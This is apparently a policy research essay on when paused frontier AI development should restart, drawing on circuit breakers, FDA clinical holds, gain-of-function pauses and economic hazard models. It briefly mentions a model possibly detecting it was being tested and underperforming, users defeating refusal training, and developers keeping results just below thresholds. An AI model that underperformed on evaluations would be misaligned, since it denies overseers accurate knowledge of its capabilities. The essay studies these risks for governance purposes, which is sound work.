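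*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study in the Investment Analysts Journal, found that the two halts failed to stabilise the market. They delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and contributed to more volatility and speculation.

### How people behave as a halt approaches

Investors who expect to need cash have a reason to sell before a trading halt, because they won't be able to sell during it. If many do this, their sales push the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

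*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker, which isolates the effect of the rule. In the model, as the price approached the trigger, volatility rose sharply, trading surged, and large falls became more likely than large rises. The higher volatility made a halt more likely. Chen and colleagues report that their analysis of market data supports these predictions. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that a circuit breaker for falling prices also tended to lower the share price.

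Other research has produced similar findings, though some of it rests on few cases. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that reached their own upper price limits during a market collapse. The pull towards those limits was stronger when a market-wide halt was more likely. On one measure, it was six times as strong once the index came within 3 percent of the threshold for a halt.

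In the mathematical model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the mere presence of a circuit breaker attracts the price towards its trigger. This attraction is weaker when the halt is based on volatility instead of price, so the choice of trigger may reduce the effect.

Epidemics can have the opposite feedback. Report 9 considered it highly likely that people would change their behaviour substantially without any government order. If people stay at home because they see infections rising, they slow the rise and make a formal trigger less likely. An approaching threshold can therefore make a suspension more or less likely, depending on what the people affected stand to gain by acting early.

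AI developers could gain a good deal by acting before a pause starts. A company that expects its next evaluation to trigger one might bring forward a release, begin its largest training run early, or give its staff early access to a model. If the pause would apply to the whole industry, each company would also have a reason to get ahead of its rivals before it starts. This is an inference from markets, and the analogy is imperfect. A trader can't stop the exchange from publishing the index, but a developer that runs its own evaluations can postpone them or choose an easier version. The developer might then keep its reported results just below the threshold instead of racing past it.

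A pause clause can remove some of these incentives. Sales made before a circuit breaker halts trading still stand, so traders can gain by selling early. An AI pause clause can cover training runs already under way and models already in use, which makes starting early less valuable. It can also fix evaluation dates in advance.

The timer is a poorer model for AI. A 15-minute halt may help when investors are panicking or need time to find buyers, because it can change what they know and how they feel, but it can't help when the news really is bad. MIT Sloan quotes Chen questioning whether the US market needed to stop so often in 2020, when it was going through "a major fundamental shock". A dangerous capability is more like bad news than panic, because it will still be there when the timer runs out.

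### The clinical hold on drug trials

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can start the trial 30 days later unless the FDA objects. A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way. The rules for these holds are in section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

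The FDA can impose a hold on a drug trial if it would expose participants to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the researchers are unqualified, or if the company has not provided enough information to assess the risks. It can also hold a later-stage trial whose design clearly cannot answer the trial's question. None of these grounds has a numerical threshold. During a hold, the company may not recruit new participants, and it must take existing participants off the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

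The FDA must give the company a written explanation within 30 days of imposing the hold. This explanation largely determines the restart condition, because the company can get the hold lifted by correcting the cited deficiencies or otherwise satisfying the agency that the trial can proceed. The company sends a "complete response" that addresses each issue, and the FDA has 30 days to answer. Even if the FDA misses that deadline, the company can't resume until the agency notifies it that the hold is over.

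The FDA can also impose a partial hold. It might let a company continue at low doses while the agency reviews data on higher ones, or let existing patients stay in a trial but bar new ones. If all trials under an application remain on hold for a year or more, the agency may make the application inactive. A company can appeal a hold, but it can't restart the trial on its own judgement.

The restart date can depend heavily on which regulator decides. AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials worldwide on 6 September 2020, after a volunteer in Britain developed an unexplained neurological illness. The British trial resumed on 12 September with the regulator's agreement. The FDA kept the American trial on hold almost six weeks longer, until 23 October, when it had finished reviewing safety data from all the trials.

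Of the four kinds of rule, the clinical hold seems to be the closest match for an AI capability trigger. During a hold, the drug stays just as toxic, but the dose, the monitoring, the choice of participants or the evidence about the cause can change. A model likewise stays just as capable during a pause, so its developer would have to improve its safeguards or show that the original concern was mistaken. A hold also does not require the regulator to predict every problem in advance, because the regulator sees what went wrong before specifying what the company must fix.

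The FDA can draw on decades of earlier trials when it judges whether a correction is adequate, while AI evaluators have a much shorter record. The harm from a drug trial also falls mainly on people who have agreed to take part and whom doctors are monitoring. A stolen or uncontrolled AI model could harm people who had no say in the restart. Both differences suggest that an AI regulator would need stronger evidence before lifting a hold. They also make the regulator more likely to delay safe work, since it would often have no good way to tell whether the evidence was sufficient.

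An outside decider also needs legal authority and access to the company's data. The FDA has both because a company can't lawfully start the trial without going through it.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

In this debate, gain-of-function research means experiments that could make a virus more dangerous or help it spread more easily. Supporters argue that the experiments help scientists recognise and prepare for threats. Critics worry that an accident or misuse could start a pandemic.

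On 17 October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. Agencies could make exceptions for research that public health or national security urgently required, and the National Institutes of Health let some projects continue.

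The government tied the end of this pause to a new policy. No measurement could have ended it, because the danger of an experiment does not fall with time. The government commissioned a study of risks and benefits and asked an advisory board for recommendations, which the board delivered in May 2016. On 19 December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such projects, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months.

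The framework changed which experiments could receive money but didn't make the experiments themselves any safer. Work restarted one project at a time, because a panel now had to review each proposal before the department funded it. The panel had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether there was a safer way to answer the same question.

If a restart condition requires only that a government adopt a framework, a poor one will satisfy it. In January 2023, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the framework set no standard for deciding when researchers could "reasonably" anticipate a more dangerous virus. Funding agencies had to make that judgement when choosing which projects to send for review, so a risky project might never reach the panel.

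The dispute reopened in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". He signed the order one day before a stricter policy from the previous administration was due to take effect. The order also ended funding for such research in China, Iran and some other countries. The suspension was to last at least until the government completed a new oversight policy, for which the order allowed 120 days. Restarting therefore again depended on a policy that officials still had to write, although they could continue the suspension afterwards.

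Governments could end an AI pause in a similar way, for instance by requiring a licence for each large training run. Few companies can afford such runs, so case-by-case review might be practical. The length of the pause would then depend on progress in safety research and on how fast officials agreed on the licensing rules. The 2014 pause suggests that reaching agreement could take years even for a small field.

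Stopping frontier AI development would be harder, however, than stopping gain-of-function research. The US government could halt gain-of-function projects by withholding money, though this did not bind privately funded laboratories. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a government that wanted to pause it would need the power to forbid it or control over something developers need, such as advanced chips.

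## Why a capability trigger needs a different test for restarting

Stopping work doesn't change a model's weights, so its dangerous abilities don't fade during a pause. A rule that requires measured capability to fall before restarting, as the epidemic rules did with their measures, would keep the developer paused indefinitely or let it restart after a test that happened to understate those abilities.

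Capability thresholds are usually defined without taking safeguards into account. The Frontier Model Forum defines them as abilities that may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". A model therefore stays over the threshold even if its developer builds excellent safeguards, so the restart test has to measure the safeguards as well as the model.

### Capability and safeguards on one chart

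Suppose evaluators grade a model's dangerous ability from 1 to 4 and the developer's safeguards from 1 to 5, with level 3 safeguards just enough for a level 3 model. Work must stop when the safeguards are below the model's level, and it can restart when they are at least one level above it. The table shows what this hypothetical rule requires for each combination of levels.

| | Capability 1 | Capability 2 | Capability 3 | Capability 4 |
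|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards 5** | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| **Safeguards 4** | Run | Run | Run | No change |
| **Safeguards 3** | Run | Run | No change | Pause |
| **Safeguards 2** | Run | No change | Pause | Pause |
| **Safeguards 1** | No change | Pause | Pause | Pause |

"No change" means that work continues if it was running and stays stopped if it was paused.

A developer with level 2 safeguards starts training a model at capability level 1. Training moves the developer right along its row. It can continue at capability level 2 but has to stop at level 3. Waiting leaves it in the same cell. Better safeguards move it up the column, but level 3 safeguards only match the model's capability, so the pause continues until the safeguards reach level 4.

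This is the thermostat rule applied to a different indicator. Let C be the capability level, S the safeguards level and m the margin, which is one level here:

- If work is running, stop when C − S is above 0.
- If work is paused, restart when C − S is at or below −m.
- Otherwise, stay as you are.

Capability rarely falls, but the developer can reduce the shortfall C − S by raising S. Without the margin, a developer could restart with safeguards that only just matched its model, and a little more training would trigger another pause.

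Safeguards don't fit on a single scale, because strong protection against theft doesn't help if the model gives dangerous advice to anyone who rephrases the question. Each risk therefore needs its own chart, and a cautious clause would end the pause only when the conditions for restarting are met on every chart. A developer can also move down a column without removing any safeguards, for example when users find a way around its refusal training.

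### Four restart conditions

A drafter can specify that the pause ends when the indicator falls back, when safeguards reach a stated standard, when someone accepts a safety case, or when a set period expires.

Waiting for the indicator to fall before restarting makes sense when the indicator is a rate of incidents, but a lower capability score often reflects a change in the test more than a change in the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. Participants' scores improved 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, just under the 2-fold threshold Anthropic had set in advance. Evaluators then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the dip could be noise, or the model may have detected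 that it was being tested and underperformed. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also lowers its score, but anyone who steals the weights may be able to undo the refusals with further training.

Some indicators related to capability fall during a pause only because the model is used less. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold, which is met when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. If a developer stopped using such a model, the developer's progress would soon slow, but the model would be just as able to speed up research when work resumed.

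A stated standard for safeguards avoids these problems, because the developer can meet it through its own work and an auditor can check the result. But the standard could be too weak. The essay *We're not ready* warns that a temporary ban could end in an "unpause" because of protective measures that look attractive but are insufficient. This is most likely when the standard is a list of measures to install. A company can satisfy the list with a monitoring system that misses most misuse, so the standard should specify how well each measure has to perform.

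A safety case allows for problems that no list anticipated, because the developer has to argue that the whole arrangement is safe for this particular model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends one for a hypothetical single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Any employee worried about an imminent, extreme risk could trigger an initial halt, but before training resumed, technical teams would have to convince the board, with clear evidence, that it would not pose intolerable risks. They would also have to present emergency plans for dangers that emerge once staff are using the model.

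The value of a safety case depends on who judges it, since a board that wants to restart may accept a weak one. A deeper difficulty is that tests can cover only the problems someone has thought of. A reader of Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* raised this in 2023. The reader wanted strong evidence that there were no other catastrophic problems, and wanted the pause to continue if nobody could estimate whether there were. Hubinger agreed with the concern and said it was why he favoured tests of whether developers understand their models. No such test existed then, so a clause that applied the reader's standard could have led to a pause of many years.

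Letting a period expire is the weakest condition for a capability trigger. In Gan's economic model, the hazard after a pause of length v is

$$\text{hazard} = w\,e^{-mv}$$

where w is the hazard at the start and m (unrelated to the margin above) is the rate at which safety research adds protection. If the researchers make no progress, m is zero and the hazard is the same after two years as on the first day. A fixed period is still useful as a minimum, or as a date on which the developer has to report what it has achieved.

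Of the four, I expect a measured safeguards standard combined with a safety case to work best, because the standard limits how generous the judges can be and the safety case covers what the standard leaves out.

### When better testing shows a false alarm

Sometimes the model was never as dangerous as the first test suggested. Developers often act before they are sure, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5 as meeting its High threshold for biological risk despite saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met it. If a pause starts on that basis, better testing can justify ending it without new safeguards. On the chart, the developer moves left because the original grade was wrong.

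The evidence for a false alarm should be stronger than the evidence that raised the alarm. Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. Two successes in ten attempts are enough, since the true success rate is then probably between 3 and 56 percent. Before restarting, the developer needs to know how high the rate could be. If the model fails all ten attempts in a retest, its true rate could still be as high as 31 percent by the same method. Lowering that limit below 3 percent would take about 120 failures in a row.

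The retest also has to give the model at least as good a chance of succeeding as the original test did. In the network simulation, success rises with the amount of text the model can process during an attempt, and evaluators saw no sign of a plateau at 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by allowing fewer tokens. More testing can also make a model look more dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts according to an April 2026 report, and in six according to a later evaluation.

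### Coordinated pausing and the higher safety threshold

The idea of a harder test for restarting appeared early in the literature on conditional pauses. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme under which one developer's discovery of a dangerous capability would pause the others too. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
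2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same for similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

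Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | Other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
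| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

They considered voluntary pausing the most feasible but least desirable version. Under a pausing agreement, a developer could ignore the pause and pay the penalty, and a joint decision to restart might break competition law. They thought a mutual auditor came closest to combining effectiveness with a realistic chance of adoption, but wanted governments to eventually require pausing by law.

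Restarting is harder to coordinate than stopping, because the developers are in different positions. Alaga and Schuett expected the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model had failed did. They also worried that a leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals. A company that is behind might want a pause so that it can catch up.

They call the danger threshold and the safety threshold for restarting "two sides of the same coin", but suggest setting the safety threshold higher, in the sense of a stricter standard of safety. If the indicator is a danger score, that means a lower score. In practice, they suggest, the model might have to pass a harder and more varied set of evaluations than the one it failed.

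More demanding tests make a dangerous model less likely to pass by luck, and more varied tests make it less likely that they all miss the danger for the same reason. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of passing any one test. Its chance of passing three tests is under 3 percent if the tests fail independently, but could still be close to 30 percent if they all share the same weakness. Using several varied tests also makes a safe model more likely to fail at least one. If it has a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing each independent test, it would pass all three only 73 percent of the time.

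It isn't clear from the paper exactly what has to pass the restart evaluations. A model that still has a dangerous ability should fail a harder test of that ability, however good its safeguards are. For the suggestion to work, some of those evaluations have to test the model and its safeguards together, for example by having skilled attackers try to get dangerous help from the protected product.

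Alaga and Schuett also don't set either threshold, say how far apart the two should be, or define which models count as similar. They call for more research on when a developer understands a capability well enough and what precautions are adequate, and they expect that decision-makers will need discretion in each case.

### What counts as adequate safeguards

A restart clause is circular if it lets work resume when safeguards are adequate, but defines adequate safeguards as those that make it acceptable to resume. Critics pressed this objection in 2026 as OpenAI began to restart paused work. OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at its "Critical" risk level to allow time to work out further mitigations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If a company writes the restart standard during the pause, it can follow its process perfectly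 and outsiders still won't know how much safer the work has become.

Hahn, in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026), made a similar complaint about a proposed worldwide pause. Anthropic had acknowledged that a credible pause needs to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but had not specified these itself. Hahn asked how well researchers would have to understand a model's internals, and which institutions would have to exist, before work could resume. He argued that a pause without such criteria is "merely a deferral".

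The best reply is that drafters can already specify parts of the standard. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security against theft, based on which attackers a developer could withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. A clause could name one of these levels. For monitoring, a clause could require the developer to replay past incidents and catch a stated share of them, including every serious one. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had run such a replay before restoring limited internal access to one model some weeks earlier, though it had not published a pass mark in advance.

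Anterola and colleagues show how to derive a number for controls on access. They estimate that if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public interface, cybercrime would cause about $68 billion of additional expected harm a year. They compare this with a benchmark of $1 billion, which they take from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. The safeguards then have to reduce exposure, meaning the expected harm as a share of what public access would cause, to

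$$\text{maximum exposure} = \frac{\text{acceptable harm}}{\text{harm under public access}} = \frac{1}{68} \approx 1.5\%$$

An auditor would check this by measuring how often false identities pass customer checks, how often users defeat the model's refusals, how often misuse escapes monitoring, and how easily attackers can steal accounts or weights.

Anterola and colleagues stress that the 1.5 percent is only illustrative. It is based on cybercrime costing the world $500 billion a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would move the limit on exposure from about 7 percent down to 0.7 percent. They could not derive a usable threshold for biological weapons, because no existing test covers the whole process from planning to release, and there have been almost no real attacks to check an estimate against.

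Someone also has to choose the acceptable harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose stating this choice directly, for instance as a limit on how much an AI system may increase the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime. The definition of "adequate" is then no longer circular, because it means keeping the risk below a level chosen beforehand. The choice remains a value judgement, but the public can see it and argue about it.

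Another reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* worried that pressure for measurable criteria would lead researchers to test what is easy to measure and neglect what matters. The worry is reasonable for risks such as deception, where nobody knows what a good test would look like. It is less of a concern for theft or customer checks, where evaluators can measure performance now. A clause could set numbers for those and state that it has no restart test yet for the rest.

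### Progress during the pause

A safeguards standard can become outdated before the developer meets it. While one company is paused, rivals and academics may find better training methods, and users may build better tools around existing models. *We're not ready* points out that such improvements could make a model more dangerous after someone has stolen its weights, even though the weights stay the same. The developer then moves to the right on the chart while paused. If new tools raise its model from capability 3 to capability 4, level 4 safeguards are no longer enough to restart, and the developer needs level 5.

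The same is true of the limit on exposure. Suppose better tools increase the harm that public access would cause by 5 percent a month. After a year, the harm is 80 percent higher and the limit has fallen from 1.5 percent to about 0.8 percent. A developer that spent the year reaching the original target would still have to roughly halve its remaining exposure.

The first training run after a pause could bring a larger jump in capability. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers restricted to small models during a pause might keep improving their algorithms, then combine those improvements with full computing power as soon as it ends. Safety work can add to the jump, since some methods for making models safer also make them more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power for such work and capping the capability gains it may produce. But those limits bind only the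 developers that have agreed to them, and the resumed run can also use methods published elsewhere. The restart standard should therefore be high enough for the model the developer expects to have by its next evaluation, which may be much more capable than the one it stopped.

Progress outside the company can also reduce the danger during a pause, as software companies fix vulnerabilities and defenders use AI to detect attacks. Anterola and colleagues' $68 billion figure leaves out these benefits. If AI-assisted defence prevented three-quarters of the harm from common crimes such as phishing, the total would fall to about $31 billion, and the limit on exposure would rise from 1.5 to 3.3 percent. A clause can allow for change in either direction by fixing the acceptable harm in advance and recalculating the required safeguards shortly before the restart.

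A second dangerous model adds risk even when an equally dangerous one is already available, because it gives attackers another set of weights to steal and another product to misuse. Developers may still argue that a rival's progress justifies a lower standard because their own model then adds little risk. The first version of Anthropic's policy did not accept other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, but a later version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold. If drafters want to allow restarts on these grounds, they should put the permission in an escape clause, so that the company has to admit it is resuming without adequate safeguards.

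## How large the gap between stopping and restarting should be

A developer that expects to have a stronger model by its next evaluation needs a restart standard stricter than the one that stopped it. How much stricter depends on the losses from restarting too early, from staying paused too long, and from each stop or restart. Economists have studied a similar problem for firms that open and close, where the cost of switching alone is enough to create a gap between their opening and closing thresholds.

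### A gap from switching costs alone

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) asked when a firm should enter or leave a market if the price of its product moves at random. In his base case, each unit costs 1 to produce, entering costs 4, and leaving is free. The interest rate is 2.5 percent a year, and the price has no trend and a volatility of 10 percent a year.

A firm that ignored the uncertainty would enter at a price of 1.10, which covers production plus interest on the entry cost, and leave at 1.00. The best policy is to enter only when the price rises to about 1.47 and leave only when it falls to about 0.77. Between those prices, an idle firm stays idle and an active firm stays active.

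The firm waits to enter because the price might fall again soon after it has paid the entry cost of 4. It waits to leave because the price might recover, and it would then have to pay the 4 again. The firm always knows the exact price, so noise does not explain the waiting. A developer that found it costly to stop and restart would therefore have a reason to use two thresholds even if its evaluations were perfect.

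Dixit found that the gap is significant even when the entry cost is small. Solving his equations with an entry cost of 0.4 gives thresholds of about 1.17 and 0.87, so cutting the cost by 90 percent shrinks the gap by only a little over half. With the original entry cost and a volatility of 20 percent, the gap widens, with thresholds of about 1.78 and 0.65.

### The cost of each mistake

The firm in that model bears its own losses, but an AI developer that restarts too early puts other people at risk. The rule therefore has to include their losses as well.

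Suppose, using invented numbers, that running an unsafe model does 19 units of expected harm a month, and that keeping a safe model paused loses 1 unit of benefit a month. If p is the chance that the model is unsafe, running and pausing have the same expected loss when 19p = 1 − p, or p = 5 percent. If switching caused no loss, the developer should stop above 5 percent and restart below it, with no gap.

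Suppose the developer loses half a unit with each switch and looks one month ahead. Then stopping is worthwhile only if p is above 7.5 percent, and restarting only if p is below 2.5 percent. If an unsafe model would do 99 units of harm instead of 19, the break-even point falls to 1 percent and the thresholds to 1.5 and 0.5 percent.

Greater potential harm makes both the stop and restart thresholds stricter. It widens the gap between them only if the pause clause has already fixed the stop threshold, because then only the restart threshold can move. Greater losses from delay have the opposite effect.

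Between 5 and 7.5 percent, the model is too dangerous to run, and the developer keeps running it only because stopping is expensive. That is a problem for a safety rule, and a drafter can avoid it by setting the stopping threshold at the break-even point and putting the whole gap below that point. In the example, the developer would stop above 5 percent and restart below 2.5 percent.

### The hazard that returns at restart

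So far, the danger has been the same just before and just after a restart. In Gan's economic model of AI risk, it jumps.

A hazard, in this model, is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it adds up for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge, which is what researchers have learned about aligning, inspecting and testing models, reduces both by the same proportion:

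$$\text{hazard} = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

F is capability and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The function h gives the state hazard, k gives the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. During a pause Ḟ is zero, so only the state hazard remains.

Gan applies the model to a scenario whose main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation. The scenario starts when AI fully automates coding. At full speed, it ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, and the chance of catastrophe during that time is 75 percent. The risk ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 5 percent, for three companies combined. Without a pause, the hazard exceeds the ceiling just after month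 13.

In this scenario, state and step hazard are equal at full speed, so a lab that stops at the ceiling at once halves its hazard from 0.0492 to 0.0246, although nobody has learned anything. If the rule allowed a restart at any hazard below 0.0492, the lab could resume immediately and would be back at the ceiling. The paused hazard therefore has to be at most 0.0246, half the ceiling, just for the lab to comply at the moment of restart. This follows from the model's arithmetic, though Gan doesn't present it this way.

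Even half the pause threshold may be too high for restarting after a long pause. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a lab that waits a year has four times as much. If it puts its usual half into capability research, it advances twice as fast as before and its step hazard doubles. The total hazard is then three times the paused hazard, and the restart threshold falls to 0.0164. To return to its old pace, the lab should use only an eighth of its computing power for capability research.

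### Restarting with later models in mind

A lab that restarts at a hazard of exactly 0.0246 reaches the ceiling immediately and exceeds it as soon as its models improve. To avoid stopping again soon, it has to lower the hazard further before restarting.

The table shows this calculation for a lab that stops when it reaches the ceiling in month 13. During the pause, the lab moves the computing power it used for capability research to safety research, which lowers the hazard by about 17 percent a month. It then resumes at its old pace, with its usual 5 percent of computing power going to safety. The figures are calculations from the scenario, and the last pause length matches the one Gan reports.

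| Development possible before the next stop | Paused hazard needed at restart | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0246 a month | None |
| 1 month | 0.017 | 1.9 months |
| 3 months | 0.0065 | 7.2 months |
| 4.9 months (to the end of the scenario) | 0.0010 | 17.2 months |

To finish without another stop, the lab has to restart at about one twenty-fourth of the hazard level that would be allowed on the day it restarts. The requirement is this strict because, at full speed, three-quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months.

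With the wide gap, the lab pauses once, for 17.2 months. If it restarted as soon as it was allowed, it would stop repeatedly, and its short pauses would add up to the same 17.2 months because each month of research adds the same amount of knowledge. The single long pause is safer because the lab gains that knowledge before it builds its most dangerous models. The chance of catastrophe over the whole scenario is then about 32 percent, compared with about 58 percent for many short pauses, which leave the hazard at the ceiling whenever work is running.

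This favours a wide gap, as long as research on today's models still helps with later ones. If much of it stops being useful, the lab gains less from learning early. Gan compared start dates for a single 12-month pause in a full-speed scenario, ignoring the ceiling. Starting immediately was best if all the knowledge carried over. If half of it was lost by the end and safety research also tripled in productivity as models improved, starting in month 9 was best.

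### Slower restarts

The restart threshold is half the ceiling only if work resumes at the old pace. A lab that resumes at a fraction r of that pace brings back only that fraction of the step hazard, so

$$\text{restart threshold} = \frac{\text{ceiling}}{1+r}$$

Restarting at half pace raises the threshold from 0.0246 to 0.0328, and restarting at quarter pace raises it to 0.0394, so a slower restart narrows the gap. A regulator can also work in reverse, as Gan does, and calculate the fastest pace that a given level of safety knowledge allows.

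However, a lab that develops slowly spends more months operating each dangerous model, which adds state hazard without avoiding any of the steps. Gan simulated a lab that slows down just enough to stay at the monthly ceiling and puts the freed computing power into safety research. It finishes its riskiest stretch no more than 12 months late, but its chance of catastrophe is still about 65 percent. A lab that instead pauses for 12 months at the start and then follows the original path has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, although it exceeds the ceiling near the end.

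Slowing down can even backfire. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the scenario assumes, staying at the ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 95 percent, because the lab spends years running dangerous models while learning little. (That comparison adjusts the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent chance.)

A different economic model gives a stronger reason to go slowly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator overseeing a firm that may know more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm it causes. Both learn about the technology by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, so a firm that goes slowly keeps the option of halting at a lower level if bad news arrives.

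They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. This limit caps how much the firm can scale up in each period and changes as information arrives. The guarantee holds however the firm learns, and for a wide range of firms that are more willing to take risks than society is. With a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would still want to follow it at every later date.

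A speed limit has no separate stop and restart thresholds. Under it, a pause is a period in which the cap doesn't rise, and a restart is a small increase in the cap. This approach would suit a regulator that can adjust permissions often, and it reduces the need to get one large restart decision right. A later section covers the pauses of 2026, which show how developers have staged restarts in practice.

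Time-consistency is also a reason to be wary of very wide gaps. A regulator might announce an extremely strict restart threshold to frighten companies into being careful. But once a company had paused and met a reasonable standard, the regulator would have little reason to keep it stopped. Companies could foresee this and discount the threat.

The two models differ on the value of restarting slowly, partly because they address different uncertainties. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask whether the technology is dangerous, which waiting helps answer. Gan assumes it is dangerous and asks how quickly research can make it safer. A slow restart is therefore more useful when the developer mainly needs information, and a longer pause when the developer already knows what protection it lacks.

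### The safety cost of staying paused

A long pause most obviously hurts customers and investors. A pause can also reduce safety if it stops training but leaves the current model in operation.

In Gan's model, an extra month of pause is worthwhile if the knowledge it adds removes more future hazard than the current AI creates during that month. Early in the scenario, an extra month easily meets this condition because the AI is fairly harmless and most of the danger lies ahead. It stops being worthwhile just before month 16 if the lab keeps its usual safety budget during the pause, or in month 16.7 if the lab moves its capability research computing into safety.

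After those dates, a strict restart threshold would increase the risk by keeping a dangerous system running for longer. The model does not include the option of switching that system off. A real clause could require the developer to withdraw the system or restrict its use once the hazard of operating it passes a stated level. Late in development, a clause that covers only training should have a narrower gap than one that also covers operation.

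### The time a rival allows

A company or country that pauses for long enough will lose its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country's frontier AI stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan's scenario uses that year as a limit, so each level of capability may arrive at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

The ceiling and the deadline can conflict. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, so the total is at least 17.2 months. (The longest pause in the table above is the same length only by coincidence.) The lab has 30 months, which is 18 months of full-speed development plus the 12 that the rival allows.

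The scenario assumes that a month of safety research at the usual budget removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the true productivity is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) of that, no rule can satisfy both promises. Productivity would have to be higher still if any computing power went to developing the model.

Gan also found a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. Under this policy, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. It then follows the original development path a year late, using an eighth of its computing power for development and the rest for safety research. For values between 0.57 and 0.69, it is not known whether such a policy exists.

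At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, a version of the policy that paused the lab for 7.5 months would also leave an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. Better evidence about how well safety research works could therefore shorten a pause considerably.

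The conflict gets worse under less favourable assumptions. Suppose again that half of the safety knowledge is lost by the final model and that safety research becomes three times as productive along the way. A lab that paused immediately, then returned to its usual safety budget, would need to pause for 35.5 months to stay under the ceiling, but only 12 months are available. Starting the pause later doesn't solve the problem. Under the scenario's original assumptions, the same kind of pause would take 17.2 months, which is still too long.

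The year-long policy succeeds under those original assumptions because the lab keeps nearly all its spare computing power in safety research after it restarts. This suggests that drafters could let a developer that commits to much more safety work after restarting resume at a higher hazard than one that plans to return to its usual level of safety work.

A clause with both a strict restart test and a maximum length also has to state which takes precedence. If the maximum length does, the work may restart however dangerous it still is. If the safety test does, the pause could last far longer than the drafters expected. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, a lab that slowed down to stay under the ceiling would fall 25 months behind, and at a quarter of the assumed productivity it would fall 52 months behind.

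The one-year allowance is uncertain. The AI Futures Project points out that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. Drafters who want a deadline could tie it to evidence of a rival's progress instead of to a date, though that would give a paused company a reason to exaggerate how close its rivals are.

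### How far to trust the numbers

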